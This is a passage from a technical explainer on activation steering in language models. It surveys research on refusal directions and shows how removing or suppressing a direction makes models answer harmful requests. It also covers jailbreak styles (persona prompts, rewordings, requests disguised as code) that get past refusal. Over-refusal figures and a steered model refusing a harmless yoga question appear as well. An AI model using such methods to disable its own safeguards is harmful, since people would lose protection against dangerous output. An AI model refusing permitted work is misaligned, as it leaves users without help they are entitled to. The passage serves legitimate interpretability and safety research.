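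Suppose the activation for a new reply is $(1, 1, 2)$. A strength of 1 changes it to $(1, 3, 2)$, a strength of 2 to $(1, 5, 2)$, and a strength of −1 to $(1, -1, 2)$. Suppose the model is choosing between "Hello" and "Hey", and the later layers give "Hello" a score advantage equal to the second number minus 2. The probability of "Hello" is then 27% without steering, 73% at a strength of 1, 95% at 2 and 5% at −1. In a real model, formality would be spread over many coordinates, and the later layers are not linear, so the effect of a larger $\alpha$ is much harder to predict.

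Averaging cannot remove a difference that occurs in every pair. If the third number represented length, and the formal reply were longer in both pairs, both differences could be $(0, 2, 1)$. Adding the vector would then make replies longer as well as more formal. More such pairs wouldn't help, but matching the reply lengths within each pair would.

### One pair or hundreds

A single pair of prompts is sometimes enough to make a steering vector. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love". When they added the result to a model's activations, it continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". Their method, Activation Addition (ActAdd), pads the shorter prompt until both have the same number of tokens, and keeps a separate difference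 for each token position. An ActAdd "vector" is therefore a short sequence of vectors, which the method adds at a chosen place in the new prompt. Adding a wedding vector at the best layer of GPT-2 XL raised the share of completions containing wedding-related words from about 2% to more than 90%.

"Love" and "Hate" differ in more ways than sentiment, though, and a single pair can't average out those other differences. Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) uses hundreds of multiple-choice questions, each with one answer that shows the behaviour and one that shows its opposite (Panickssery, Gabrieli et al., 2023, *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*). CAA makes two copies of each question, adds "A" to the end of one and "B" to the end of the other, and records the activation at that letter. The text before the letter is identical in both copies, so it cancels exactly when the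 activations are subtracted, but the letters themselves cancel only if "A" and "B" show the behaviour equally often across the questions. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) uses the same formula for the single-pair and many-pair versions.

Panickssery and colleagues added each vector at every position after the user's prompt and tested seven behaviours on 50 new questions each. In Llama 2 13B Chat, the average probability of the answer that showed corrigibility (accepting changes to oneself) was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 at a strength of 1 and 0.45 at −1. For refusal, it was 0.78 without steering, 0.86 at 1 and 0.56 at −1. The sycophancy score fell from 0.63 both when they added the vector (to 0.60) and when they subtracted it (to 0.56), so the paper's claim of consistent steering for all seven behaviours doesn't quite hold at this strength in this model.

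### Principal components and probes

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023)uses the first principal component of the differences, the direction along which they vary most, instead of their average. Principal component analysis subtracts the average before finding this direction. In the example, the two differences, $(0,2,1)$ and $(0,2,-1)$, have the average $(0,2,0)$, and subtracting it leaves only the noise, $(0,0,1)$ and $(0,0,-1)$. Zou and colleagues therefore flip the sign of every other difference. The second difference becomes $(0,-2,1)$ and the average becomes $(0,0,1)$. Subtracting this average leaves $(0,2,0)$ and $(0,-2,0)$, which both lie along the formality direction.

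A principal component has no natural length, and the calculation doesn't show which end is the formal one, so the researcher has to settle both afterwards. Zou and colleagues also point out that a direction that can be used to detect a behaviour may not control it.

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tried to make LLaMA-7B more truthful. An attention block consists of many heads, each of which copies its own information between positions. For every head, they trained a probe, a linear classifier that predicts from the head's activation whether an answer is true. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. The best probe was right 83.3% of the time, while many did no better than chance. Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) shifts the outputs of only the heads with the most accurate probes, typically 48.

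They tried several directions for the shift, each at the strength that worked best for it. The score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model can't score well by always declining to comment.

| Direction | Score |
|---|---|
| No steering | 30.5% |
| Random | 31.2% |
| The probe's own weights | 34.8% |
| Difference in means | 42.3% |

The best direction for classifying answers is not the best one for changing them. One likely reason is that a classifier gives little weight to noisy coordinates. Suppose true and false answers differ on average by $(2, 1)$, and within each group the coordinates are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 4 and 1. The best linear classifier divides each average difference by the variance, which gives weights of $(0.125, 1)$. Adding a vector in this direction hardly changes the first coordinate,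 where the two groups differ most on average.

### Vectors learned by gradient descent

A researcher can also find the vector by gradient descent, much as ROME finds its new value. The loss is usually cross-entropy on a response that shows the behaviour, so a steering vector learned this way has a token-level target.

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, replaced cross-entropy with a preference objective called RePS. Their training data contain an ordinary response $y$ to each instruction $x$, and a response $y^c$ that works in a concept, such as terms related to apple trees. With the vector added, training tries to increase

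$$\Delta^+ = \frac{\beta}{|y^c|}\log p_{+v}(y^c \mid x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|y|}\log p_{+v}(y \mid x),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response. The weight $\beta$ is at least 1, and it is larger when the unsteered model considers $y^c$ much less likely than $y$. A second term, $\Delta^-$, covers the opposite case. It removes any positive component along $v$ from the activations, and then asks for the ordinary response to be the more likely one. The full loss is $-\log\sigma(\Delta^+) - \log\sigma(\Delta^-)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function.

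Cross-entropy only makes $y^c$ more likely, while RePS also makes $y$ less likely under steering and trains the model's behaviour when the direction is absent. BiPO, an earlier preference method, kept the steered model close to the unsteered one. RePS drops this constraint, which Wu and colleagues argue makes little sense when the goal is a response that the unsteered model would almost never give.

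The scores below come from AxBench, a benchmark for steering towards concepts. Each score combines ratings for expressing the concept, fluency and following the instruction, with a maximum of 2. The larger models had a different test set and longer responses, so scores are mainly comparable within a column.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
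| Difference in means | 0.297 | 0.322 | – | – |
| Vector trained with BiPO | 0.199 | 0.217 | – | – |
| Vector trained with cross-entropy | 0.663 | 0.788 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
| Vector trained with RePS | 0.756 | 0.892 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| A prompt asking for the concept | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.486 | 1.547 |

RePS scored higher than cross-entropy in every column, though only slightly in the larger models. Prompting the model for the concept worked better than RePS in three of the four columns. Both learned vectors did far better than the difference in means, perhaps partly because Wu and colleagues copied the difference-in-means scores from the original AxBench study and tuned only their own vectors.

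RePS suppressed a behaviour better than prompting did when a user tried to bring it back. In one test, users told Gemma-3-12B to ignore rules about how it should respond. Steering against the unwanted behaviour scored 0.870 with a RePS vector and 0.728 with a cross-entropy vector, while a system prompt before the user's message scored 0.427. So a vector with a token-level target can keep working when the wording changes, at least for simple rules like these.

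### Measuring from a reference point

Plain addition moves every activation by the same amount. In the formality example, a strength of 1 raises a reply's second number from 1 to 3, which is as formal as one of the formal examples. But if the reply is already formal, with a second number of 4, the same addition raises it to 6, which is beyond both formal examples. Another common operation removes the component along $v$. This sets the second number to 0, although the casual examples had 1 and 2. Zero is only the origin of the coordinate system and needn't correspond to the absence of a behaviour.

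Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, fix this by measuring from the average activation without the behaviour, $\mu^-$. If $\mathrm{proj}_v$ means the component along $v$, their rule is

$$h' = h - \mathrm{proj}_v(h) + \mathrm{proj}_v(\mu^-) + \alpha v.$$

The rule replaces the current amount of the behaviour with the average amount from the examples without it, then adds $\alpha v$. In the example, whatever the second number was before, $\alpha = 0$ sets it to 1.5, the casual average, and $\alpha = 1$ sets it to 3.5, the formal average.

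Marshall and colleagues tested the rule on refusal in ten models. With plain addition, whether Llama 3 8B refused depended on the prompt as well as the strength. With affine steering, the prompt mattered much less, though they got the cleanest results at strengths slightly outside the range from 0 to 1. In Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent model, removing the component produced gibberish, while affine steering produced coherent text.

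Affine steering towards refusal would make a model useless if it were always applied, because the model would refuse every prompt. It would need a separate way to select which prompts to apply it to, like the detector in the gated steering described earlier.

### Layer, position and strength

Researchers mostly choose these settings by trying many values. In Llama 2 7B Chat, which has 32 layers, Panickssery and colleagues found the largest effects around layer 13 for every behaviour they tested. Activations from the refusal questions separated only by answer letter until layer 10, where they began to separate by behaviour. So a vector taken from an early layer may not capture the behaviour, and one added very late has few layers left to affect. Simple topics may need less processing, since the wedding vector already worked at the first layer of GPT-2 XL, though it worked best at layer 6 of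 48.

Methods differ more in which token positions they change. ActAdd changes a few positions in the prompt, CAA changes every position after the prompt, and Marshall and colleagues changed every position in the text.

Steering too strongly damages the output. Panickssery and colleagues limited the range of strengths they used because larger values made the text worse. In ITI, stronger steering made LLaMA-7B answer "I have no comment" more often, which counts as truthful but uninformative, so the combined score rose and then fell. Strengths are also hard to compare between methods. In CAA, a strength of 1 means the full distance between the two averages, while ITI's typical strength of 15 means 15 standard deviations. A random vector of the same length is therefore a useful control, and *What Does Activation Steering Control?* uses one. Without this control, it is hard to tell how much of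 an effect comes from the direction and how much from disturbing the model.

### Just before the behaviour

How well a steering vector works depends heavily on the text used to compute it. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) found that averaging activations over text full of emoji works badly as a way to get a vector for emoji-heavy writing. They steered Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B towards 20 targets, including topics, styles, refusal and nonsense. They varied the source text and the token positions they read activations from, and searched the same kinds of layers and strengths each time. A steered reply counted as a success if another model judged that it showed the target and was still readable.

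| Source text | Last token only | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Instruction, question and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

The best source text contains a request for emoji but no emoji. Its last token is the point where the model is about to start an emoji-heavy answer. When the text also included the finished answer, success with the last token fell by about half. Ye and colleagues conclude that good vectors come from states in which the model is about to perform the behaviour, and that states in which it has already done so are much less useful.

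The 0.426 in the second column looks like an exception. Their explanation is that a model in the middle of an emoji-heavy answer is usually about to write another emoji, so an average over the answer includes many of the useful states. To test this, they computed a direction from states just before the behaviour and removed it from the averaged vectors. Success fell from 0.521 to 0.305 in Gemma, from 0.527 to 0.334 in Qwen and from 0.231 to 0.149 in Llama.

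They also used tasks in which the behaviour ends once the answer appears, such as giving the opposite of "big". Vectors made from states just before "small" worked far better than vectors made from text that already included it. The comparison is not fully controlled, because they read the last token in one case and averaged over all tokens in the other. CAA also doesn't quite fit the account, since it reads activations at the answer letter, after the choice. Perhaps the model is about to elaborate on the answer at that point, but that is a guess.

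A state just before the behaviour still contains a lot of irrelevant information. One of Ye and colleagues' source texts for the topic of dogs ends with "During the week, I feel less stressed with my". The model is about to write "dog", but it is also in the middle of a sentence about stress. To remove the sentence's contribution, they ran the same ending without the earlier instruction and examples, and subtracted the result. This cancels shared content as in the formality example, but the two texts match more closely. Compared with subtracting ordinary contrasting examples, this method raised success from 0.601 to 0.863 in Gemma, from 0.348 to 0.546 in Llama and from 0.584 to 0.725 in Qwen.

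These are the best scores from any setting in the search, so settings fixed in advance would probably score lower. When Ye and colleagues chose the settings on one set of questions and tested on another, reading just before the answer still scored higher than averaging over the answer.

### Choosing a vector without reading the output

A search over layers and positions produces many candidate vectors. For refusal, researchers often rank them by whether the steered output begins with typical refusal words. This is unreliable because some compliant answers, such as "I can do that!", begin like refusals, and some refusals, such as "Here's why I cannot help", begin differently.

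*COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) ranks the candidates by activations instead. It computes a difference in means at every layer for each of the last five positions before the reply, which gives 160 candidates in a model with 32 layers. It then compares activations only at the 10% of layers where harmful and harmless prompts produce the least similar ones. If a candidate represents refusal, adding it on harmless prompts should make their activations resemble those on harmful prompts. COSMIC measures this resemblance by cosine similarity, makes the reverse comparison too, and picks the candidate with the highest total. The method still depends partly on the model's output, because it discards candidates that change the model's predictions on harmless prompts too much.

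The vectors COSMIC chose worked about as well as those chosen from output text, and sometimes worse. The method is more useful when the output text gives no information. Siu and colleagues used a system prompt to make models refuse everything during selection, and COSMIC still found vectors that worked nearly as well as before. But several vectors became much weaker when the models also refused everything while the researchers computed the candidates, because better selection can't make up for a poor contrast in the examples.

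### Where the vector's effect goes

A vector added at a middle layer can affect every later block. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, traced this effect for refusal vectors in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. They studied only refusal, so a vector for another behaviour, such as formality, could affect the later blocks differently.

An attention head does two jobs. It computes scores that determine how much to copy from each position, and it transforms the information that it copies. Let $a_j$ be the share that a head takes from position $j$, and $W$ the matrix that transforms the information. If a researcher adds $\alpha v$ at every position, and one ignores the rescaling at the start of each block, the head's output becomes

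$$\sum_j a_j W(h_j + \alpha v) = \sum_j a_j W h_j + \alpha W v,$$

because the shares add up to 1. Whatever the head attends to, its output shifts by the same vector, $\alpha W v$. When Cheng and colleagues compared $Wv$ with the model's vocabulary, many heads gave words about harm and refusal. One head in Gemma gave "prohibition" and "forbidding". This sometimes happened even when the steering vector itself matched no meaningful words.

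To test whether steering works mainly through the attention scores or the copied information, researchers steered the models while holding one of the two at its unsteered values. Holding the attention scores fixed reduced the effect of steering by 8.83% on average, while holding the copied information fixed reduced it by 64.00%. In one test, Llama 3.2 3B was steered to refuse harmless requests and complied with only 3% of them. It complied with 14% when its attention scores were held fixed, and with 99% when the copied information was held fixed, so steering then had almost no effect.

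Part of this result may come from adding the vector at every position, which changes the attention scores for all positions by similar amounts. The softmax that converts these scores into shares is unaffected by a change common to all of them. A vector added at only a few positions could have a larger effect on what the heads attend to. The vector also acts through the MLP blocks. Removing it from their inputs reduced the effect by 45.17%, almost as much as the 47.00% from removing $\alpha Wv$ in every head.

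Most of a steering vector's effect depends on a small share of the network's connections. Cheng and colleagues ranked the connections between the model's parts by their importance to the steered output. When they kept roughly the top 10% at their steered values and set the rest to their unsteered values, they preserved at least 85% of the vector's effect on next-token scores.

In the two smaller models, vectors trained by cross-entropy and by a preference objective pointed in rather different directions from the difference in means and from each other, with cosine similarities between 0.10 and 0.42. Yet all three vectors worked in much the same way. Their important connections overlapped by about 90% or more, and the connections found with one vector also carried most of the effect of the others.

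This makes more sense if most of a vector's coordinates have little effect. Cheng and colleagues set the least important coordinates to zero, and the vectors kept most of their effect until about 85% were zeroed in Gemma, 88% in Qwen and 96% in Llama. Zeroing coordinates at random preserved the effect only up to about 40%. The three kinds of vector also shared more of their important coordinates than expected by chance.

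## What does the vector between refusing and complying capture?

A refusal vector is the difference between two sets of activations, so what it captures depends on how the two sets differ. The term "refusal direction" covers vectors built from several contrasts. The most common contrast is between harmful and harmless prompts, on the assumption that the model refuses the harmful ones and answers the rest. Another is between a refusal and an answer to the same prompt. Others use pairs of example answers written in advance, as CAA does with its multiple-choice questions.

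### How recognising harm gets mixed in

Suppose one number in a model's activation measures how strongly the model detects harm. It is 4 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones. A second number is 3 when the model is about to refuse and 0 when it is about to answer. The model refuses nine out of ten harmful prompts and one out of ten harmless ones.

| Contrast | First average | Second average | Difference |
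|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts minus harmless prompts | (4, 2.7) | (0, 0.3) | (4, 2.4) |
| Refused prompts minus answered prompts | (3.6, 3) | (0.4, 0) | (3.2, 3) |
| One harmful prompt, refused minus answered | (4, 3) | (4, 0) | (0, 3) |

The vector computed from harmful and harmless prompts captures harmfulness more than refusal. Adding more prompts of the same kind would not fix this, as with reply length in the formality example. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) instead sorts prompts by whether the model refused them. In the example, this helps only a little because most refused prompts are harmful. It would help more with borderline prompts, which a model may refuse or answer whether or not they are harmful.

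Only contrasting two replies to the same prompt removes the harm number completely. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) averages activations over the first 32 tokens of a refusal and of a harmful answer to the same prompt. The prompt's effect cancels out, but the replies also differ in topic and wording. A model that refuses doesn't also give the harmful answer, so that answer was obtained by suppressing a refusal vector computed from harmful and harmless prompts, which makes the new vector partly dependent on the old one.

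With example answers to the same question, the question cancels out too. However, the model then processes an answer it did not generate, and if the answers are full sentences, refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" become part of the vector. CAA avoids the second problem by using single letters as answers.

### The single-direction result

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) argued in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that refusal depends on one direction. They studied 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference between the mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They did this at the template tokens, which the chat format places between the user's instruction and the model's reply. This gave them a vector for each layer and token position,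 and they kept the one that changed refusal most effectively on separate prompts without changing much else.

When the researchers removed the vector's direction from the activations, the models refused far fewer of 100 harmful instructions. Adding the vector made the models start refusing harmless instructions that they normally answered. For example, when asked for three benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that yoga could be dangerous.

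This is strong evidence that one direction is enough to control refusal in these models. It doesn't rule out that other directions would also work, or show that this one represents refusal rather than harm. The yoga reply fits either interpretation, because the model may have come to represent yoga as harmful, or it may have started a refusal and then given the kind of reason that usually follows.

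### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

To separate harmfulness from refusal, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used harmful instructions that a model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused. Activations at the last token of the instruction clustered by whether the instruction was harmful, regardless of the model's response, while those at the last template token clustered by whether the model refused. The same prompts can therefore give a harmfulness direction or a refusal direction, depending on where one reads the activations. Zhao and colleagues reported a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two directions in Llama 2.

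Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless instructions, so refusal rates cannot distinguish them. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked models whether a request could cause harm, and allowed only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. For a request to make a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction did not change it.

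The cake result is ambiguous because "No" is also a typical refusal word, so the refusal direction might make it more likely regardless of the model's judgement. A harmful request gives clearer evidence. When asked whether a request to make a bomb could cause harm, the model answered "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction changed the answer to "No". A vector that made the model register more harm should not change the answer this way. In an online discussion of the work, Zhao and colleagues described the direction as mostly eliciting refusal words, and left open whether models have a more general concept of declining to answer. If they are right about the direction, a target built on it may be more like a token-level target on "I cannot" than its definition suggests.

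The harmfulness signal is often still present when the model fails to refuse. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the clusters at the last instruction token. On Qwen2, the detector identified 75% of harmful prompts that used persuasion to get past refusal, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier.

The separation between the two directions also depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Chua and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between them peaked around layer 12 and fell through layers 20 to 28. They then examined layer 27 while the model read prompts that had got past its refusal training. Prompts that gave the model a persona suppressed only the refusal direction, prompts reworded by an attacking model suppressed only the harmfulness direction, and requests disguised as code suppressed both. Once the model was writing its harmful answer,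 the harmfulness signal returned, though more weakly for the disguised code.

Chua and colleagues conclude that attacks succeed by suppressing at least one of the directions. But with the reworded prompts, the refusal direction could be active at the end of the prompt without the model refusing. The model also kept complying while it answered the persona and reworded prompts, even though both signals were strong. At least at this layer, a large component along the refusal direction doesn't guarantee a refusal.

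### More than one refusal direction

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of averaging activations. They looked for directions that controlled refusal in both directions, as in the original result, while leaving the model's other output unchanged. They found many, some of which form cones of up to five dimensions. In a two-dimensional cone with basis vectors $b_1$ and $b_2$, every direction

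$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2, \qquad \lambda_1, \lambda_2 \ge 0,$$

controls refusal, except when both coefficients are zero.

Two directions at right angles can still affect each other, because changing a model's activations along one can alter them along the other at a later layer. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore also searched for directions that remain unaffected by interventions on the others, and again found several. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier result, because if refusal takes several steps, disrupting any one of them could be enough to prevent it.

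Their results also suggest that the difference in means captures more than refusal. Removing the difference-in-means direction from Gemma 2 9B lowered its TruthfulQA score from 61.1 to 52.8, while removing a learned direction lowered it only to 56.7. Across seven models, using learned directions reduced this drop by 40% on average.

Models also refuse for reasons other than harm, for example because a question is incomplete or asks for something they cannot do. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate vectors for 11 categories of refusal in three models. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between the vectors for different categories was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to orthogonal.

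Yet these vectors all had very similar effects on the refusal rate. The test prompts were chosen so that the unsteered models refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. With every vector, steering made Gemma refuse at least 92% of each group. The choice of vector affected the style of the refusals more than their rate. A vector from prompts that treat the model as a person produced refusals stressing that the model was not human, while one from incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion.

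At such high refusal rates, though, differences between the vectors are hard to detect. Joad and colleagues also tested weaker steering. Refusals of harmful and harmless prompts again rose together, but the vectors for reasons other than safety took effect more gradually. In Qwen-7B-Chat, the vector from incomplete questions had essentially no effect, leaving refusal rates at 50% for harmful prompts and 47% for harmless ones. Removing a vector computed from safety refusals left refusal rates of roughly 30% to 50% on prompts the models refuse for other reasons.

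Joad and colleagues attribute the pattern to features shared by different kinds of refusal. Using sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation into many features of which only a few are active at once, they found that some features were active across many kinds of refusal, while others were specific to particular topics or styles. An average over one kind of refusal would contain both, which would explain how vectors can point in different directions and still have much the same effect.

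### Refusal in other languages

The vector varies less with language than with the reason for refusing. For *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 other languages. Vectors from different languages were roughly parallel. In most languages, adding a vector from English, German or Thai reduced models' rate of compliance with harmful requests to near zero.

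Adding the English vector to Gemma-2-9B reduced the share of harmful requests it answered to zero for most languages, but only from 58% to 28% for Yoruba. Without steering, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba, compared with 29.2% in Korean and 1.9% in English.

Parallel vectors across languages may reflect a shared representation of harm as much as a shared decision to refuse. The prompts are translations of each other, so the difference in harmfulness is the same in every language. In Llama-3.1-8B, the vectors were most similar across languages around layer 12, where Chua and colleagues found harmfulness and refusal hardest to separate.

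A shared refusal direction also doesn't produce refusals if harmful prompts don't move the activations far enough along it. Wang and colleagues attribute weaker refusal outside English to poorer separation between harmful and harmless prompts, which they measure with a silhouette score (higher means more distinct clusters). In Llama, the score was 0.50 for English, 0.32 for Yoruba, and 0.22 for German. The English result fits this explanation, but the German and Yoruba results don't, because the model answered only 3.5% of harmful requests in German even though the German clusters were less distinct than the Yoruba ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the score can be misleading for Yoruba, where the harmful prompts cluster tightly but in the wrong place.

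### When the model reasons first

Everything so far concerns models that reply straight after the prompt, but reasoning models first write a chain of thought and may decide whether to refuse while writing it. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) generated five chains of thought for each of 1,946 prompts and five replies from each chain. In all four models, replies that followed the same chain were much more consistent in whether they refused than replies that followed different chains for the same prompt. So the prompt alone often didn't determine whether the model would refuse. In a model trained on another model's reasoning, the first sentence of the chain was enough to determine this for some prompts.

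In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested how a refusal vector interacts with the chain of thought. They steered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B away from refusal on 100 harmful requests that it normally refused. They varied both the chain of thought and whether steering was on while the model wrote its reply.

| Steering during the reply | Chain of thought | Harmful requests answered |
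|---|---|---|
| No | Original | 0% |
| Yes | Original | 39% |
| Yes | None | 70% |
| Yes | Written again under steering | 94% |
| No | Taken from the steered run | 48% |

The original chain helped the model keep refusing when steering pushed it toward complying. A chain written under steering preserved about half of the steering's effect after the steering stopped. The vector therefore acts partly through the text the model writes before its reply. The evidence comes from one model and 100 prompts, and a model that normally reasons may behave unusually without a chain. But the large difference between keeping the chain and regenerating it would be hard to explain if refusal depended only on activations at the end of the prompt.

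Yamaguchi and colleagues also found refusal directions in their four models, using prompts that a model consistently refused or consistently answered. Removing these directions weakened refusal less reliably than in ordinary chat models. It also reduced scores on harmless reasoning tests by a relative 5% to 30%, so the directions evidently contained something the models used for other tasks.

### How training changes the vector

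The vector also depends on how the model learned to refuse. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (September 2026), Nguyen, Dras and Naseem compared three training methods on the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. Supervised fine-tuning trains on example replies. Reasoning-augmented fine-tuning adds an explanation of why the request is safe or harmful before each reply. Preference training, here using a method called ORPO, trains on pairs of chosen and rejected replies.

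The researchers matched the hyperparameters and tried to match the training data across methods. Both kinds of fine-tuning used 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. ORPO needs a rejected reply for every prompt, so it was trained on a different set of 11,179 prompts. Differences between the two kinds of fine-tuning are therefore easier to attribute to the method than differences involving ORPO.

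The table shows the share of 2,000 adversarial harmful prompts that succeeded, followed by the rate of over-refusal on XSTest.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5% / 6.0% | 59.1% / 0.4% | 51.2% / 17.2% |
| Supervised | 47.8% / 59.6% | 44.2% / 36.0% | 35.3% / 62.4% |
| Reasoning-augmented | 45.3% / 42.8% | 38.6% / 0.8% | 36.6% / 24.0% |
| Preference (ORPO) | 21.8% / 34.4% | 3.4% / 31.6% | 18.8% / 32.0% |

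Nguyen and colleagues computed a refusal direction for each model from 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. Each training method moved the direction away from the base model's, and the three methods' directions also differed from one another. In all three models, supervised and preference training produced directions more similar to each other than to the one from reasoning-augmented training. In Gemma, the similarity between those two was still 0.72 in the late layers. The prompts differ in harmfulness, although the paper calls them "refusal-compliance prompts", so some of this movement may come from changes in how the models represent harm.

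The direction's strength at each layer was measured as the length of the difference vector divided by the average length of the activations at that layer, because activations grow from layer to layer. In Llama and Qwen, supervised and preference training gave a clear peak, at layers 22 to 27 of Llama's 32 and 22 to 30 of Qwen's 36. Reasoning-augmented training gave a gradual rise with no sharp peak. In Gemma, by contrast, preference training made the direction strongest in the late layers. If the activations come from the end of the prompt, as in the work of Arditi and colleagues, the gradual rise might mean that the choice between refusing and complying is not yet fixed at that point in a model trained to reason first, but the experiment doesn't test this.

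The choice of layer also mattered when the researchers added the vector to strengthen refusal. They compared the five layers where the direction was strongest with the five that had the largest causal effect on refusal when activations were swapped in from another prompt. In the reasoning-augmented Gemma model, steering at the layers with the strongest direction reduced the attack success rate from 36.0% to 17.2%, while steering at the other five reduced it only from 38.0% to 32.8%. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, hardly changed.

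The same approach reduced successful attacks on the supervised Qwen model from 32.8% to 5.6%, but the model's MMLU accuracy fell from 59.0% to 30.0%. In the supervised Llama model, accuracy fell from 35.5% to zero at half that steering strength. So a vector computed the same way can be fairly specific to refusal in one model and overlap heavily with other abilities in another.

Nguyen and colleagues describe a three-way trade-off. Ideally, refusal would not depend on a few components, strengthening it would not reduce other abilities, and small local edits could correct its mistakes. None of the training methods achieved all three. But they tested only three methods and three models, so this may be a coincidence rather than a conflict between the goals.

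The preference-trained Gemma model came fairly close to meeting the conditions. Steering it away from refusal reduced over-refusal from 31.6% to 20.4%, while successful attacks rose only from 3.2% to 4.0% and MMLU accuracy stayed at 45.0%. The model failed the third condition because Nguyen and colleagues want corrections to work on single components, and steering one attention head did not help. They also treat over-refusal as the main drawback of preference training, although supervised training caused more of it in every model.

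### What the vector leaves open

A representation-level objective built on a refusal vector would specify how far activations should lie along one direction, at certain layers and token positions, on a chosen set of prompts. In the example at the start of this section, the vector from harmful and harmless prompts was $(4, 2.4)$, with a length of 4.66. An objective might require activations on harmful prompts to have a component of 4.66 along this vector. The activation $(4, 2.4)$ meets this target, but so do $(5.44, 0)$, which represents more harm but no move towards refusal, and $(0, 9.07)$, which represents an upcoming refusal but no harm.

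Chua and colleagues' HARC, a method for strengthening refusal, deals with this by naming both directions. For a harmful prompt, part of its loss is

$$\max\big(0,\, m - \cos(h_{\text{inst}}, v_{\text{harm}})\big) + \max\big(0,\, m - \cos(h_{\text{post}}, v_{\text{ref}})\big),$$

where $h_{\text{inst}}$ is the activation at the last instruction token, $h_{\text{post}}$ is the one at a template token after it, and $m$ is the required similarity. On harmless prompts, the loss penalises any positive similarity to either direction. A similar pair of terms covers the first 32 tokens of the reply. HARC also trains on refusal text with ordinary cross-entropy, so it still relies partly on a token-level target for the refusal itself.

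The harmless prompts in this loss matter as much as the vector. A refusal vector doesn't determine which requests the model should refuse, and Joad and colleagues' steering raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. The distinction between the two has to come from the training prompts, as it does with a token-level target. The objective also doesn't constrain the other directions that can control refusal, or what a reasoning model writes in its chain of thought, unless it includes terms for them.

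The target can also go out of date because training moves the refusal direction. A vector computed from the original model may no longer control refusal in the edited model. HARC recomputes its directions at regular intervals and blends them with the old ones, so its target changes along with the model.

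## How does a steering vector become a change to the weights?

A steering vector affects a model only while someone adds it to the activations. To make the effect permanent, an editor has to change the weights so that they shift the activations in the same way, or train the model to behave as if the vector were still being added. For some simple kinds of steering, new weights can reproduce the shift exactly.

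### Exact conversions

Suppose an editor wants a model to write formally all the time. The formality vector in the earlier example was $v = (0,2,0)$, and steering adds $\alpha v$ to the residual stream after a chosen layer. The last step in that layer multiplies $k$ by the matrix $W$ and, in some models, adds a constant vector $b$, called a bias. Since

$$h_{l-1} + a_l + (Wk + b) + \alpha v = h_{l-1} + a_l + Wk + (b + \alpha v),$$

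changing the bias from $b$ to $b + \alpha v$ gives exactly the steered activations. Many recent models have no bias at this point, so the editor has to add one.

The new bias acts at every token position in every conversation, so it can't limit steering to the tokens after the user's prompt, as CAA does. It also can't switch steering on for only some requests, as a detector can.

Other kinds of steering multiply activations instead of adding to them. For example, an editor could double the formality component of whatever $W$ writes, turning $(1,1,2)$ into $(1,2,2)$. This is a linear map with the matrix $A = \mathrm{diag}(1,2,1)$, and because $A(Wk) = (AW)k$, replacing $W$ with $AW$ has the same effect. Any linear map of a matrix's output can be built into the weights this way. The replacement changes only what $W$ writes, whereas applying $A$ to the whole residual stream would also change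 $h_{l-1}$ and $a_l$, which come from elsewhere in the model.

### Rank-one changes as gated vectors

A bias shifts every input's output by the same amount. A rank-one change to $W$ also adds a single fixed vector, but the amount depends on the input. For a key $k$ chosen by the editor and any input $x$,

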